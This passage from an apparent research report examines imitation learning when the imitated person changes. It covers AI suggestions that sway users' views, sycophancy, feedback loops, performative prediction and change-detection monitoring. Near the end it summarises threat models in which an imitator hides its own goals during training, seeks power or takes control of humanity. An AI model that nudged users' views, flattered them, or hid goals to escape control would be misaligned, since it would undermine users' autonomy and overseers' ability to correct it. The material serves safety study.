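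Participants then answered a survey without the assistant. About 35% of the control group said that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those whose assistant had favored that view. The shift was about 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. Laziness explains only part of the effect on the posts. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves, and the posts of those who took four to six minutes still shifted by 0.34 standard deviations. Few participants noticed a slant, and even among those whose own view the assistant opposed, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced. The survey followed the writing task within minutes, so it can't show whether the change lasted.

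A system can also influence people by agreeing with them. According to a summary in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that flattering answers can make people less willing to repair a conflict with someone else and increase their trust in and dependence on the system.

### When the change remains without the suggestion

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports the closest experiment to a loop between people and their imitator. Fifty people saw sets of twelve faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on these 5,000 answers answered "sad" for 65% of new sets.

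The network amplified the bias because it gave the answer it rated most probable. When the labels it learns from are noisy, a small bias in them can decide many uncertain cases. Glickman and Sharot tested this by training the network on correct labels with a 3-point bias added, and its own bias was also 3 points. When they trained it on random labels, 53% of which were "sad", it answered "sad" every time. Always answering "sad" maximizes agreement with those labels, just as always answering A did in the earlier example. A network that drew its answers at random from accurate probabilities would have answered "sad" about 53% of the time.

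Fifty new people then did the task, first alone and then with the network. Alone, they answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. In the second part, they gave an answer, saw the network's, and could change their own. When the network disagreed, they switched in 33% of cases. They also became more likely to answer "sad" before seeing the network's answer to a set, doing so 56.3% of the time on average and 61.4% in the last block of trials. A group that saw other people's answers instead answered "sad" 51.5% of the time, not reliably different from its 50.6% at the start.

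To separate the effect of the advice from the effect of its label, Glickman and Sharot told one group that the network's answers came from a person, and that group answered "sad" 55.3% of the time in the last block. They told another group that people's answers came from an AI, and that group answered "sad" 54.6% of the time. So some of the influence comes from the answers themselves, and some from the belief that they come from an AI. The full loop remains untested, because different people took part at each stage and nobody retrained the network on the answers it had influenced.

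The same process can improve people's judgment. In another task, 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots went from left to right. After working with an algorithm that always gave the correct figure, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. With an algorithm that overstated the figure by about 25 points, their average bias rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points. Participants believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the two effects were equally large relative to where they started.

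#### Doctors with and without the tool

Doctors may lose skill in the same way as the representative who writes worse emails because she seldom writes any. Some hospitals use software that detects growths in the colon during an examination. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 19 experienced doctors in Poland. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before it entered routine use and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

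The study was not randomized, so other changes at the hospitals, such as a different mix of patients, could explain the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, gave a similar caution in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

A later trial found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before they had the AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. Among six experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters was 28.3% before, 26.7% with the software and 27.2% afterwards. Among seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9% before, 39.5% with the software and 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences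 between patients, the less experienced doctors' rate was no better afterwards than before they had the software.

These two results conflict less than they seem to. In the Polish study, the adjusted odds of finding a growth without the software fell to 0.69 times their earlier level (95% interval 0.53 to 0.89). For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the figure was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). A drop of 11% to 24% in the odds would fit both intervals, though the comparison is rough because the studies counted different kinds of growth. The Polish doctors were also still using the software on other patients, which may affect unaided work differently from taking the software away. Training with such software may even help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better later performance among trainees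 who learned with it, but the study included only six doctors.

#### Go players after AlphaGo

Professional Go players changed over years, in response to programs that don't imitate people. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and its successor AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a superhuman program to rate more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. According to Scientific American, the quality of decisions had barely changed for 66 years before it began to climb. The study also found that players made previously unseen moves more often.

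That comparison over time can't show that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that gives stronger evidence. Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new programs and didn't improve significantly, while players with access did.

Human play also became more like the programs' play. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that the rate at which human players and a program choose the same move rose steeply after such a program became public in 2017. So the players' moves were original compared with earlier human games, but closer to the program's. An imitator trained only on games from before 2016 would now reproduce a style that professionals have partly abandoned. During the 2016 match, AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play its famous move 37. Estimates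 like that can go out of date once people have studied the program's games.

### When a model changes the data it predicts

Machine learning theorists call a prediction *performative* if making it changes what it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues set out the standard theory in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A model has parameters $\theta$, and $\mathcal D(\theta)$ is the distribution of the data that people produce once the model is in use. If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the model's loss on an observation $z$, its *performative risk* is its average loss on the data it brings about:

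$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

A *performatively optimal* model $\theta_{PO}$ has the lowest such risk of all. A *performatively stable* model $\theta_{PS}$ is the best one for the data it brings about itself:

$$\theta_{PS}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta_{PS})}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

Retraining a stable model on its own users' data leaves it unchanged, so engineers who keep retraining would stop once they reached one. But another model might still do better, because its users would produce different data.

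Retraining doesn't always reach a stable point. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives the condition under which it does. The loss must curve upwards in $\theta$ at least at a rate $\gamma$, and its slope must change at a rate of at most $\beta$ as the data or the parameters change. The data must also be $\epsilon$-sensitive, which means that moving the parameters by a distance $d$ moves the distribution of the data by at most $\epsilon d$. Retraining then converges to a unique stable point if

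$$\epsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

To see why, suppose two starting models are a distance $d$ apart. The data collected under them differ by at most $\epsilon d$, so the slopes of the two losses differ by at most $\beta\epsilon d$. Because the curvature is at least $\gamma$, the two retrained models are at most $(\epsilon\beta/\gamma)\,d$ apart. If $\epsilon\beta/\gamma$ is below 1, each round of retraining brings the model closer to the stable point.

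Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together when people react weakly. If the loss changes at a rate of at most $L$ with the data, the two models are at most $2L\epsilon/\gamma$ apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that when people react more strongly, the stable model can be the worst possible choice, even if retraining converges.

For example, suppose a system decides how many hours $\theta$, from 0 to 10, the representative spends each week on follow-up calls to a group of clients. Their interest $z$ is 0.8 times the hours she spends, and the week is worth $\theta z-\theta^2/2$ to the company. If the system is retrained each week and takes last week's interest as given, its best choice is $\theta=z$. Starting from 10 hours, it cuts the calls to 8, then 6.4, and so on toward zero. But the cuts themselves lower the clients' interest. Once we account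 for that, a week is worth $0.3\,\theta^2$, so 10 hours is the best choice and no calls is the worst.

### The phrase she uses most

The following calculations, which are this report's own and use invented numbers, apply this theory to the representative's emails. She ends 60% of her emails with "Kind regards" and 40% with "Best wishes". The company gives her a tool that suggests one of the two. She adopts the suggestion 30% of the time and otherwise follows her own habit. That rate is close to the 33% of cases in which people switched to the network's answer about faces, and somewhat above the rates at which Agarwal's participants accepted suggestions.

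Assume first that her own habit never changes. A *sampling tool* suggests "Kind regards" with a probability $\theta$ equal to its estimate of her share, so the share she actually writes is

$$0.7\times0.6+0.3\,\theta=0.42+0.3\,\theta$$

With the loss $\frac12(z-\theta)^2$, where $z$ is 1 for "Kind regards" and 0 otherwise, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.3, so the condition holds and retraining converges. If the tool starts with a wrong estimate of 0.9, she writes "Kind regards" in 69% of her emails at first, then in 63% and 61% after the company's next two retrainings. The only stable point is 0.60, which is her own habit.

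The optimal estimate is 0.675, not 0.60. By suggesting "Kind regards" too often, the tool raises her share to about 0.62. This makes her slightly easier to predict, and that gain outweighs the error in the estimate. Minimizing performative risk in this example therefore favors distorting the person slightly, while a stable model copies her faithfully.

A *top-phrase tool* always suggests the most common phrase in her record. If that is "Kind regards", her share of it becomes 0.42 + 0.30 = 0.72. If the tool starts with a wrong estimate that she prefers "Best wishes", her share of "Kind regards" falls to 0.42, and "Best wishes" becomes the most common phrase in the next batch of data. Both outcomes are stable, so the tool's initial estimate comes true whether or not it was right. The theorem doesn't apply because a tiny change in the estimate around 0.5 flips the suggestion and moves her share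 by 0.30.

#### When her habit follows the tool

Suppose that what she wrote in one round becomes her habit in the next. With the top-phrase tool, each new share is 0.7 times the last one plus 0.3. Her use of "Kind regards" goes from 0.60 to 0.72, 0.80 and 0.86, and approaches 1. If her habit stayed fixed, her use of the phrase would stay at 0.72 with the tool and return to 0.60 without it.

People probably fall somewhere between the two. In Jakesch's experiment, the shift in survey answers was about 40% as large as the shift in writing. Opinions and sign-offs are hardly comparable, but if 40% of each round's change became habit, her written share would go to 0.72, then 0.75, then 0.78. It would move more slowly toward the same end point.

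With the sampling tool, her expected share stays at 0.60, since she follows a suggestion drawn from the same distribution as her own choice. Her actual share can still drift by chance. If she writes 200 emails per round and her habit follows exactly what she wrote, her share will typically be about 0.11 above or below 0.60 after ten rounds. The same drift would happen without the tool, because it comes from her assumed habit of copying herself.

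The table tracks the top-phrase tool. Its last two columns give the KL divergence of her current behavior from the share in the tool's most recent training data and from her original 60%.

| Round | Share of "Kind regards", which is also the share of suggestions that match what she writes | Divergence from the tool's latest training data | Divergence from her original habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
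| 2 | 0.80 | 0.019 | 0.096 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.012 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.45 |

By most of the standards in the theorems discussed so far, this tool is accurate and getting better. It passes most obviously when tested on emails she wrote with the tool switched on, because its suggestions have already shaped them. A score that counts only correct guesses also favors the tool, because it never penalizes leaving out "Best wishes". By that score, the tool's suggestion is the best available in every round, so its static and dynamic regret are both zero.

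The tool would also satisfy guarantees that compare it with her current behavior, even probabilistic ones. Its divergence from its latest data shrinks every round and adds up to a finite total, which is the kind of result Cohen and colleagues' Theorem 3 gives. Balakrishna and colleagues' result for a demonstrator who settles down also applies, because the gaps between her habit in each round and her final habit add up to a finite total, so the error from drift per round goes to zero. That theorem applies whether she settled because she had learned something or because the tool kept suggesting one phrase.

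Two kinds of guarantee would reveal the tool's effect on her writing. One compares the tool with her habit before she started using it, as in the last column. The other compares it with a run in which it took no part, as in Theorems 4 and 5. Those theorems assume fairness, though, and she isn't fair if seeing the tool's suggestions changes what she writes.

The sampling tool leaves her habit unchanged on average, but it scores worse on the usual measure, which is how often a tool's suggestions match what she writes. Its suggestions match in 66% of emails, because she adopts 30% of them and the rest match by chance 52% of the time. The top-phrase tool matches in 72% of emails in the first round and 86% in the third, so a company choosing by match rate would pick the tool that changes her habit.

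People once wrote text and code unaided, but much of it now contains AI output. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. An archive that keeps only the finished product doesn't show which parts a person wrote alone. If the representative's company saves her emails but not the suggestions, the third round will look as if she had always preferred "Kind regards" 86% of the time.

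## How soon could a system notice that the demonstrator has changed?

An imitator can notice that the sales representative has changed only by comparing her current behavior with her past behavior, and it sees her current behavior only when it queries her. Most guarantees treat queries as something to minimize. Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues guarantees that the probability of a query falls to zero over time, and newer theorems about systems that ask for help are meant to ensure the same. This suits her company if she never changes, but if she does, the imitator that has observed her longest queries her least. In the travel agency, the imitator had stopped asking about client 1 long before the demonstrator's habit changed at step 20,000.

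### How many answers it takes

Statisticians call this problem *sequential* or *quickest change detection*. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, survey the methods, of which the best known is the cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, introduced by the statistician E. S. Page. It keeps a running total of the evidence that behavior has moved from an old distribution $f_0$ to a new one $f_1$:

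$$W_n=\max\left\{0,\;W_{n-1}+\ln\frac{f_1(x_n)}{f_0(x_n)}\right\}$$

Here $x_n$ is the $n$th answer, and the system raises an alarm when $W_n$ reaches a threshold $b$.

Suppose the representative used to refuse a certain discount request with probability 0.8 and now refuses it with probability 0.6. Each refusal lowers the total by 0.29, and each discount raises it by 0.69. The total keeps falling back to zero under her old habit, but under the new one it climbs by an average of about 0.105 per answer, the KL divergence of the new behavior from the old. Because the total never goes below zero, years of old behavior don't count against the new evidence. An ordinary Bayesian imitator has no such floor, so the one in the earlier example needed about 370 emails to catch up.

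A lower threshold gives faster detection but more false alarms. Xie and colleagues show a stream of random numbers whose average rises from 0 to 0.1 at the 500th number, a shift too small to see in a plot. CUSUM raised the alarm 60 numbers after the shift with a threshold of 2, but raised a false alarm at the 112th number with a threshold of 1.

If the company tolerates one false alarm per $\gamma$ queries on average, the number of queries needed after a change is approximately

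$$\frac{\ln\gamma}{\mathrm{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{old})}$$

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which tries to detect when a language model starts making things up, explains the minimum delay in terms of evidence. Each observation after the change supplies KL units of evidence on average, and the limit on false alarms requires $\ln\gamma$ units before the alarm. Each token (a word or part of one) supplies about 3.5 units there, so the theoretical minimum is between one and two tokens. Each of a person's answers usually supplies far less.

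### A shifted habit and a rare act

Neither paper works through a case like the representative's, so the figures below apply the theory to invented numbers. The company queries 1% of steps and tolerates one false alarm per 10,000 queries. At 40 emails per working day, she would take a century to reach 10,000 queries, but a company with 50 representatives would have a false alarm about every two years.

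| What changes | KL divergence | Queries by the formula | Steps by the formula | Queries, closer estimate | Steps, closer estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She refuses a discount with probability 0.6 instead of 0.8 | 0.105 | 88 | 8,800 | 56 | 5,600 |
| She does something dangerous once in 1,000 times instead of once in 10,000 | 0.0014 | 6,600 | 660,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

The formula is accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare, and it overstates both delays here. It sets the threshold $b$ at $\ln 10{,}000\approx9.2$, but *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) states only that the time between false alarms grows in proportion to $e^b$. For the discount habit the constant of proportion is about 16, so a threshold of about 6.4 is enough to make that time 10,000.

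For the rare act, the formula isn't needed. If the system raises an alarm the first time it sees her do it, there will be one false alarm per 10,000 queries, which is her old rate. After the change, it will see the act after 1,000 queries on average. Xie and colleagues report that a slightly modified CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay for any given rate of false alarms, and in this case the modified CUSUM is exactly this rule.

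Even with the closer estimates, the company would notice the new discount habit after about seven months and the dangerous act after ten years. People want safety guarantees mainly for acts like the second, and those are the hardest to recheck. The demonstrator has to do the act at least once before it can appear in her answers, and if the new rate were 1 in 100,000, that would take ten years on average even if the system queried her about every email.

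It takes even longer to notice that she has almost stopped doing something. Suppose she learns that a certain shortcut is dangerous and goes from taking it once in 1,000 emails to once in 10,000. The system can detect this change only from the shortcut's absence. To keep the same rate of false alarms, it has to wait for about 2,400 queries in a row without the shortcut. Because she still takes it occasionally, which restarts the count, this happens about 2,700 queries, or 270,000 steps, after the change. In that period, an imitator with her old habit would take the shortcut about 270 times, compared with 27 times for her.

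In practice, the demonstrator would probably tell someone that she had changed, and one message from her would be more useful than 2,700 queries. But people can only report changes they notice, and they don't notice most gradual declines in their skills or standards.

These delays assume a constant query rate, which Theorem 1 rules out for an endless run. The theorem does allow queries to become rare without ever stopping. For example, a system could query with probability $1/\sqrt t$ at step $t$, because the cubes of these probabilities add up to only about 2.6. If her discount habit changed at step 10,000, the next 56 queries would take about 6,400 steps. If it changed at step 1,000,000, they would take about 57,000. The system would eventually notice, but the later she changed, the longer it would take.

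### A minimum query rate

The simplest fix is to set a minimum query rate, though this gives up the guarantee that the rate falls toward zero. How high the minimum must be depends on what the company wants to catch. The system would have to query about 7% of steps to notice the new discount habit within a month, and 10% to notice the dangerous act within a year. The minimum would also give the representative regular practice, which helps prevent the loss of skill that makes a demonstrator unfair.

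But random queries are wasteful because most of them come when nothing looks unusual. Banerjee and Veeravalli (2012), in *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings*, study change detection with a cap on the share of observations taken before the change. In simulations, their algorithm, DE-CuSum, did significantly better than tossing a coin to decide whether to take each observation. It runs like CUSUM until the running total falls below zero, then skips some observations before resuming. According to *Data-Efficient Minimax Quickest Change Detection in a Decentralized System* (2014), DE-CuSum raises false alarms no more often than CUSUM with the same threshold.

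A simplified version would work for the representative's discounts. The system queries requests occasionally at random while the total is zero, and queries every request while the total is positive. If the random queries are rare enough that the system queries 1% of requests overall before the change, it should notice the move from 0.8 to 0.6 after roughly 1,300 steps, compared with 5,600 for purely random queries. This does not help with the dangerous act, because the total stays at zero until she first does it.

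Both methods require knowing the new behavior in advance. *Data-Efficient Minimax Quickest Change Detection with Composite Post-Change Distribution* (2014) relaxes this requirement by comparing the old behavior with whichever alternative best fits the recent observations. Someone still has to decide which behaviors to track, because a system that tracks only her discounts will not detect that she has stopped checking price sheets.

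### Collecting fresh demonstrations

Alternatively, the company could switch the system off for two days a year and let the representative handle all 80 emails herself. If they all raised the discount question, comparing them with the previous year's 80 would give about an 80% chance of detecting the move from 0.8 to 0.6, at the 5% significance level. The average delay would be about nine months, including the years when the check misses the change. So for simple habits, a yearly check takes slightly longer to detect a change than random queries spread over the year, with about the same number of answers.

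It gives better data because she writes without suggestions, so the emails show her own habits rather than the tool's influence, and she handles whole threads instead of joining halfway through. It may also suit her better. Cohen and colleagues mention a system by Hoque and others that groups its queries because people often find several in a row more convenient than the same number spread out.

A yearly check of this size would almost never catch the dangerous act, which has only an 8% chance of appearing in 80 emails at the new rate. The company can improve the odds by choosing which situations to test. Suppose the act is giving away a client's prices, and she is tempted only when another client asks about them, which happens in one email out of 100. She used to give them away in 1% of those cases and now does so in 10%, which matches the overall rates in the table. If the company sends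 her only staged requests of this kind, it needs about 40 on average instead of 1,000 ordinary queries, with the same tolerance for false alarms per answer. The company has to know in advance which situations are dangerous. She must also be unable to tell a staged request from a real one, which is as hard to ensure as hiding who wrote a draft.

### Asking for help, or stopping, when unsure

A system could also query only when it is unsure, or stop acting altogether. Three recent papers prove guarantees for such systems: *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), and *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026). These guarantees allow a good deal of change, but nearly all of it is in the demonstrator's surroundings.

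| Result | What may change | What the guarantee requires of the demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | The situations that come up, and how dangerous each action is | One fixed policy |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025, main theorem | The situations the system reaches, including ones it can't undo | One fixed policy |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025, first step of the proof | The situations and her answers | Nothing, but the comparison is with the best single policy |
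| Goel and colleagues, main theorems | How the surroundings respond to actions, between training and use | One fixed policy |
| Goel and colleagues, extension | The surroundings and her policy, between training and use | One candidate policy must nearly fit both versions of her |

#### Asking in unfamiliar situations

In the 2024 model, each action has some probability of avoiding an irreparable disaster in that round, and the system tries to get through all $T$ rounds nearly as safely as the demonstrator would. It never observes these probabilities and learns only from her answers. The key assumption is that an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one.

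This is not enough in general. Plaut and colleagues prove that if queries become rare, then in the worst case the system is almost certain to cause a disaster, even if the demonstrator never would. Their proof divides the situations into many sections, and her answer in one section gives no information about the right action in another. Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 queries. The system never queries her in at least nine sections in ten, so it has to guess there. With the assumption's constant set to 1, a wrong guess adds about 0.0025 percentage points to the average risk in a round, but the system's chance of getting through the whole run without a disaster is about 1 in 77,000.

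The same argument applies to a demonstrator who keeps changing, with periods of time in place of sections. If the safe choice could reverse from one month to the next, the system could not use her answers from March to tell which choice is safe in April. If its queries became rare, it would have to guess in most months.

The positive result requires her policy to come from a class that is simple enough to learn. The system follows a learner trained on her answers, and it also asks her whenever the situation is too far from those it has already asked about. As $T$ grows, the total added risk and the share of rounds with queries both go to zero. But the distance between situations doesn't depend on how old her answers are, so if she changes her mind about familiar requests, that doesn't trigger a question.

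One could try to repair this by counting the date as part of the situation. The situations behind old answers would then become less similar to the current one, and the system would ask again. But the assumption about similar situations would imply that an answer becomes unsafe only gradually as it ages, which is reasonable when the demonstrator's skills fade but not when the demonstrator suddenly discovers something. The guarantee of rare queries would also fail, because the bound on queries contains the largest distance between any two situations, which would grow for as long as the system runs.

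The 2025 paper extends the result to systems that also have to do their job well where some mistakes are permanent. Like Theorems 4 and 5 of Cohen and colleagues, it compares the system with a separate run in which the demonstrator acts throughout. The system makes some of its queries at random, at a rate of $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of features that describe a situation. For a planned run of a million steps, this rate is about 3% with one feature and 53% with ten. The rate stays constant during a run and is lower only for longer planned runs, so this method already has a minimum query rate.

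A change in the demonstrator would therefore show up in the learner's data, but the learner isn't built to react to it. In the concrete algorithm that Plaut and colleagues give, each wrong prediction divides a candidate's weight by the same factor, however long ago it happened, so old answers would delay the learner's adjustment just as they delay an ordinary Bayesian imitator's. Running CUSUM on the same answers would reveal the change much sooner, and the system could then discard the answers from before it.

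#### Stopping before a mistake

Goel and colleagues study a system that may stop partway through a task. It has recordings of the demonstrator's situations and actions in one environment, and recordings of only her situations in another, such as dashcam videos that don't show how the driver steered. It picks one policy that fits the first set of recordings and a small group of others that also fit, called validators. It follows the chosen policy until a validator disagrees, then stops.

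A few validators are enough because of a symmetry. If the demonstrator's true policy and $K$ validators were all drawn at random from the same distribution, the chance that the true policy would disagree before any validator did would be at most $1/(K+1)$. Goel and colleagues use a result from game theory to extend this bound to whatever policy the demonstrator actually has. For deterministic policies, the rate of needless stops in the old environment and the added cost in the new one both shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, with $n$ recordings of each kind.

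The extension covers a demonstrator who acts differently in the two sets of recordings, but only if some single policy in the class nearly fits both. Suppose that in one thread out of ten, she now does the opposite of what she used to do in situations that look the same. Any fixed policy must then disagree with either the old or the new version of her in at least 5% of threads. This adds an error to the bound on the order of the square root of 5%, about 0.22, and more recordings don't reduce it. If she acts differently only because the new situations are different, one policy can fit both sets, and this part of the error disappears.

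In a lunar lander simulation, a stopping rule with a suitable threshold almost never stopped the system in the windless conditions of its training, and made it hand over control much more often in wind. But the demonstrator was a program that couldn't change. If the demonstrator had changed and the wind had not, all the validators would still have fitted the old recordings, and the system would have had little reason to stop. Stopping more often in familiar conditions, in case the demonstrator had changed, would conflict with the requirement that the system rarely stop there.

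## Once the person has changed, whom does the guarantee describe?

When a company learns that a demonstrator has changed, it has to decide whether the system should keep copying her old habits, switch to her new ones, or aim at something else. The guarantee describes something different in each case. The choice can matter when the system imitates a doctor, though it hardly matters when it copies an email sign-off.

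Suppose a doctor sees 400 patients a year who have a persistent headache but no alarming symptoms. In the year her clinic collected records, she referred 30% of them to a neurologist. The clinic then installed an imitator trained on those records. It answers some online requests alone. When she sees a patient in person, it shows the decision she has made most often in similar cases, which for these headaches is not to refer.

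Over the next two years her referral rate fell steadily to 18%, and it stays at 18% on days when the system is down. The clinic last gave the system new answers from her six months ago, when the rate was 21%. Meanwhile, 200 doctors in the region who don't have the system went from 30% to 27% on average. (These figures are invented.)

| Referent | Referral rate | Well defined? | Observable? | Can anyone check a bound against it? | Worth matching? |
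|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor when the clinic collected the records | 30% | Yes | Yes | Yes, with old records | If her old habits were good and still suit the job |
| The doctor now, as influenced | 18% | Yes | When she acts without help | Yes, with fresh answers | If the change was for the better |
| The last version of her that the system saw | 21% | Yes | Yes, from few answers | Roughly | As a stand-in for the doctor now |
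| Her average over the three years | 26% | Depends on the period | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| The doctor as she would be had she made every decision herself | Perhaps 27% | Yes, in theory | No | Only by comparison with other doctors | Often |
| Some human or other | Any rate that some doctor has | Depends on which humans count | Partly | Loosely | As protection against disasters |
| The doctor after ideal reflection | Unknown | Disputed | No | No | Yes, almost by definition |

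Behavior cloning's guarantee describes the doctor as she was in the first year. The clinic can test the imitator on records kept out of training, and repeating the test years later gives the same result because old records don't change. An exact copy of the first-year doctor refers 120 of the 400 patients and passes every time, although the doctor now refers 72.

The guarantee in Theorem 3 of Cohen and colleagues describes the doctor as she is now, including any effect the system has had on her. Checking a copy against her therefore takes new answers from her. About 100 answers, or three months of headache patients, give an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 18% from one of 30% at the 5% significance level.

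The theorem for converging demonstrators describes the doctor as she was when she last supplied labels. Many clinics would end up with a guarantee about this earlier version of her without choosing it, because collecting labels takes a doctor's time and at some point they stop. The earlier version represents the current doctor well only if she had stopped changing by then. In this example, the gap between the two is already 12 patients a year.

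Static regret and the result of Moulin and colleagues both lead to her average, 26%. Her rate passed through that figure about eight months after the installation but didn't stay there. The average also depends on which records the clinic includes, and is 24% without the first year. It would be a sensible target if her rate had merely gone up and down with her mood, but it makes little sense for a lasting change.

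Theorems 4 and 5 use the doctor as she would be had she made every decision herself. Nobody can observe that version of her, but this matters less if she is fair, because the clinic can then use her actual answers instead. This doctor has reacted to suggestions that wouldn't exist if she worked alone, so the clinic has to estimate from other doctors, and the regional average gives 27%. But if individual doctors' changes have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, she could easily have ended up anywhere between 17% and 37% without the system, and about one doctor in 28 would have fallen to 18% or lower.

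Groups are easier to compare. If 50 doctors used the system, chance would typically move their average by only about 0.7 points, so a gap of 9 points would stand out. An imitator that still refers 30% is also probably closer to how the doctor would have practiced without the system than she now is. Her old records are a better guide to that than her current decisions.

Matching some human or other is much easier. If doctors in the region refer between 10% and 45% of such patients, every copy described so far resembles one of them. This standard is too loose to determine how the doctor's patients should fare, but it can still rule out behavior that no person would show.

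Ideal reflection is the hardest standard to pin down. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) cites as an example Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. None of the theorems in the earlier sections uses this standard. The clinic could come a little closer to it by having the doctor review 100 old cases along with their eventual diagnoses. That would show what she thinks when better informed, though she might still judge the cases by habits she picked up from the system.

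### What no human has done

The loosest referent supports a well-known safety argument. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that a system trained only to imitate people is unlikely to cause human extinction. Their reasoning has five steps:

1. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate humans well.
2. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
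3. Very few humans with such control would accept human extinction.
4. A system that took control and then caused or allowed extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell apart from one.
5. So an advanced imitation learner would probably not do this.

Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who claims the opposite has to make every step of their story plausible. Most of their paper defends the first premise against six such stories, taken from Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, David Krueger, Gwern Branwen, and Evan Hubinger and his coauthors. In most of these stories, some part of the imitator pursues its own goals.

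| How the imitation might fail | Reply |
|---|---|
| To predict people well, the system has to choose what to attend to, and the part that chooses seeks power in order to predict better | Its choices have only ever affected a computation, so the simplest account of their effects leaves out the outside world |
| The system takes seriously the idea that intelligent beings elsewhere produce its data and will slip in harmful actions at the right moment | A simpler hypothesis yields the same data without the beings |
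| "Achieve X" is a simpler rule than "achieve X as a person would", so the system learns to act optimally | No person has ever taken over the world to be sure of achieving X, and an advanced system can tell the difference |
| The system treats its own output as the start of a story about a superintelligence and continues it | The human author it imitates couldn't write a takeover plan that works in the real world |
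| Imitating a person who plans requires an ability to plan, which the system turns to taking control | Computing a plan is different from carrying it out |
| A hidden agent imitates well during training so that it can pursue its own goals later | It has no need to believe in a world that lasts beyond the next training update, and training would tend to replace it because it adds nothing to accuracy |

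They hold part of the last reply less firmly, because it depends on the architecture of the network.

The second premise is also open to the objection that people may have failed to take control of humanity only because they weren't able to. If so, history gives little evidence of what a person, or a faithful copy, would do with that power, and the argument rests mainly on the third premise. That premise is plausible for extinction, which would kill the person's own family and friends. It is less reassuring about someone who would rule over everyone else and keep them alive, an outcome the conclusion doesn't cover.

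The argument doesn't depend on any one person staying the same. The doctor was recognizably human when she referred 30% of her headache patients, and she still is now that she refers 18%. She would still be recognizably human if she became careless or rude, so the argument doesn't protect her patients from ordinary human failings.

A change in the whole population could weaken the argument, because its third premise concerns what people would accept. The second premise is a fact about the past, so no later change can make it false. Suppose people got used to leaving large decisions to AI systems and approving whatever the systems proposed. Handing over control would then be normal human behavior, and an accurate imitator trained on recent data would do it too. When people change independently, their changes partly cancel, but millions of people using the same model may all change in the same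 direction, as the Indian and American writers began to do.

The shift would have to be far larger than any in the experiments described earlier. But the share of people who would accept extinction could grow a lot and still be called "very few." If the share is one in 10,000, a million imitators that each copy a different person include about 100 that would accept extinction. If it rises to one in 100, they include about 10,000. If the imitators were trained only on data from before such a shift, the guarantee would still describe the older population, but the imitators would be out of date in other ways.

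The argument also covers only systems that imitate. Cohen and Hutter consider agents that plan over the long term, such as reinforcement learners, much more dangerous and want regulators to treat them separately. Today's leading language models don't fit neatly into either group. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes these models as reinforcement learners trained to stay close to a purely predictive model.

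### Do later selves have more authority?

The clinic has to choose a particular version of one doctor. The latest is the obvious choice because she has seen the most patients. Philosophers and AI researchers have found reasons both for and against giving the later self more authority.

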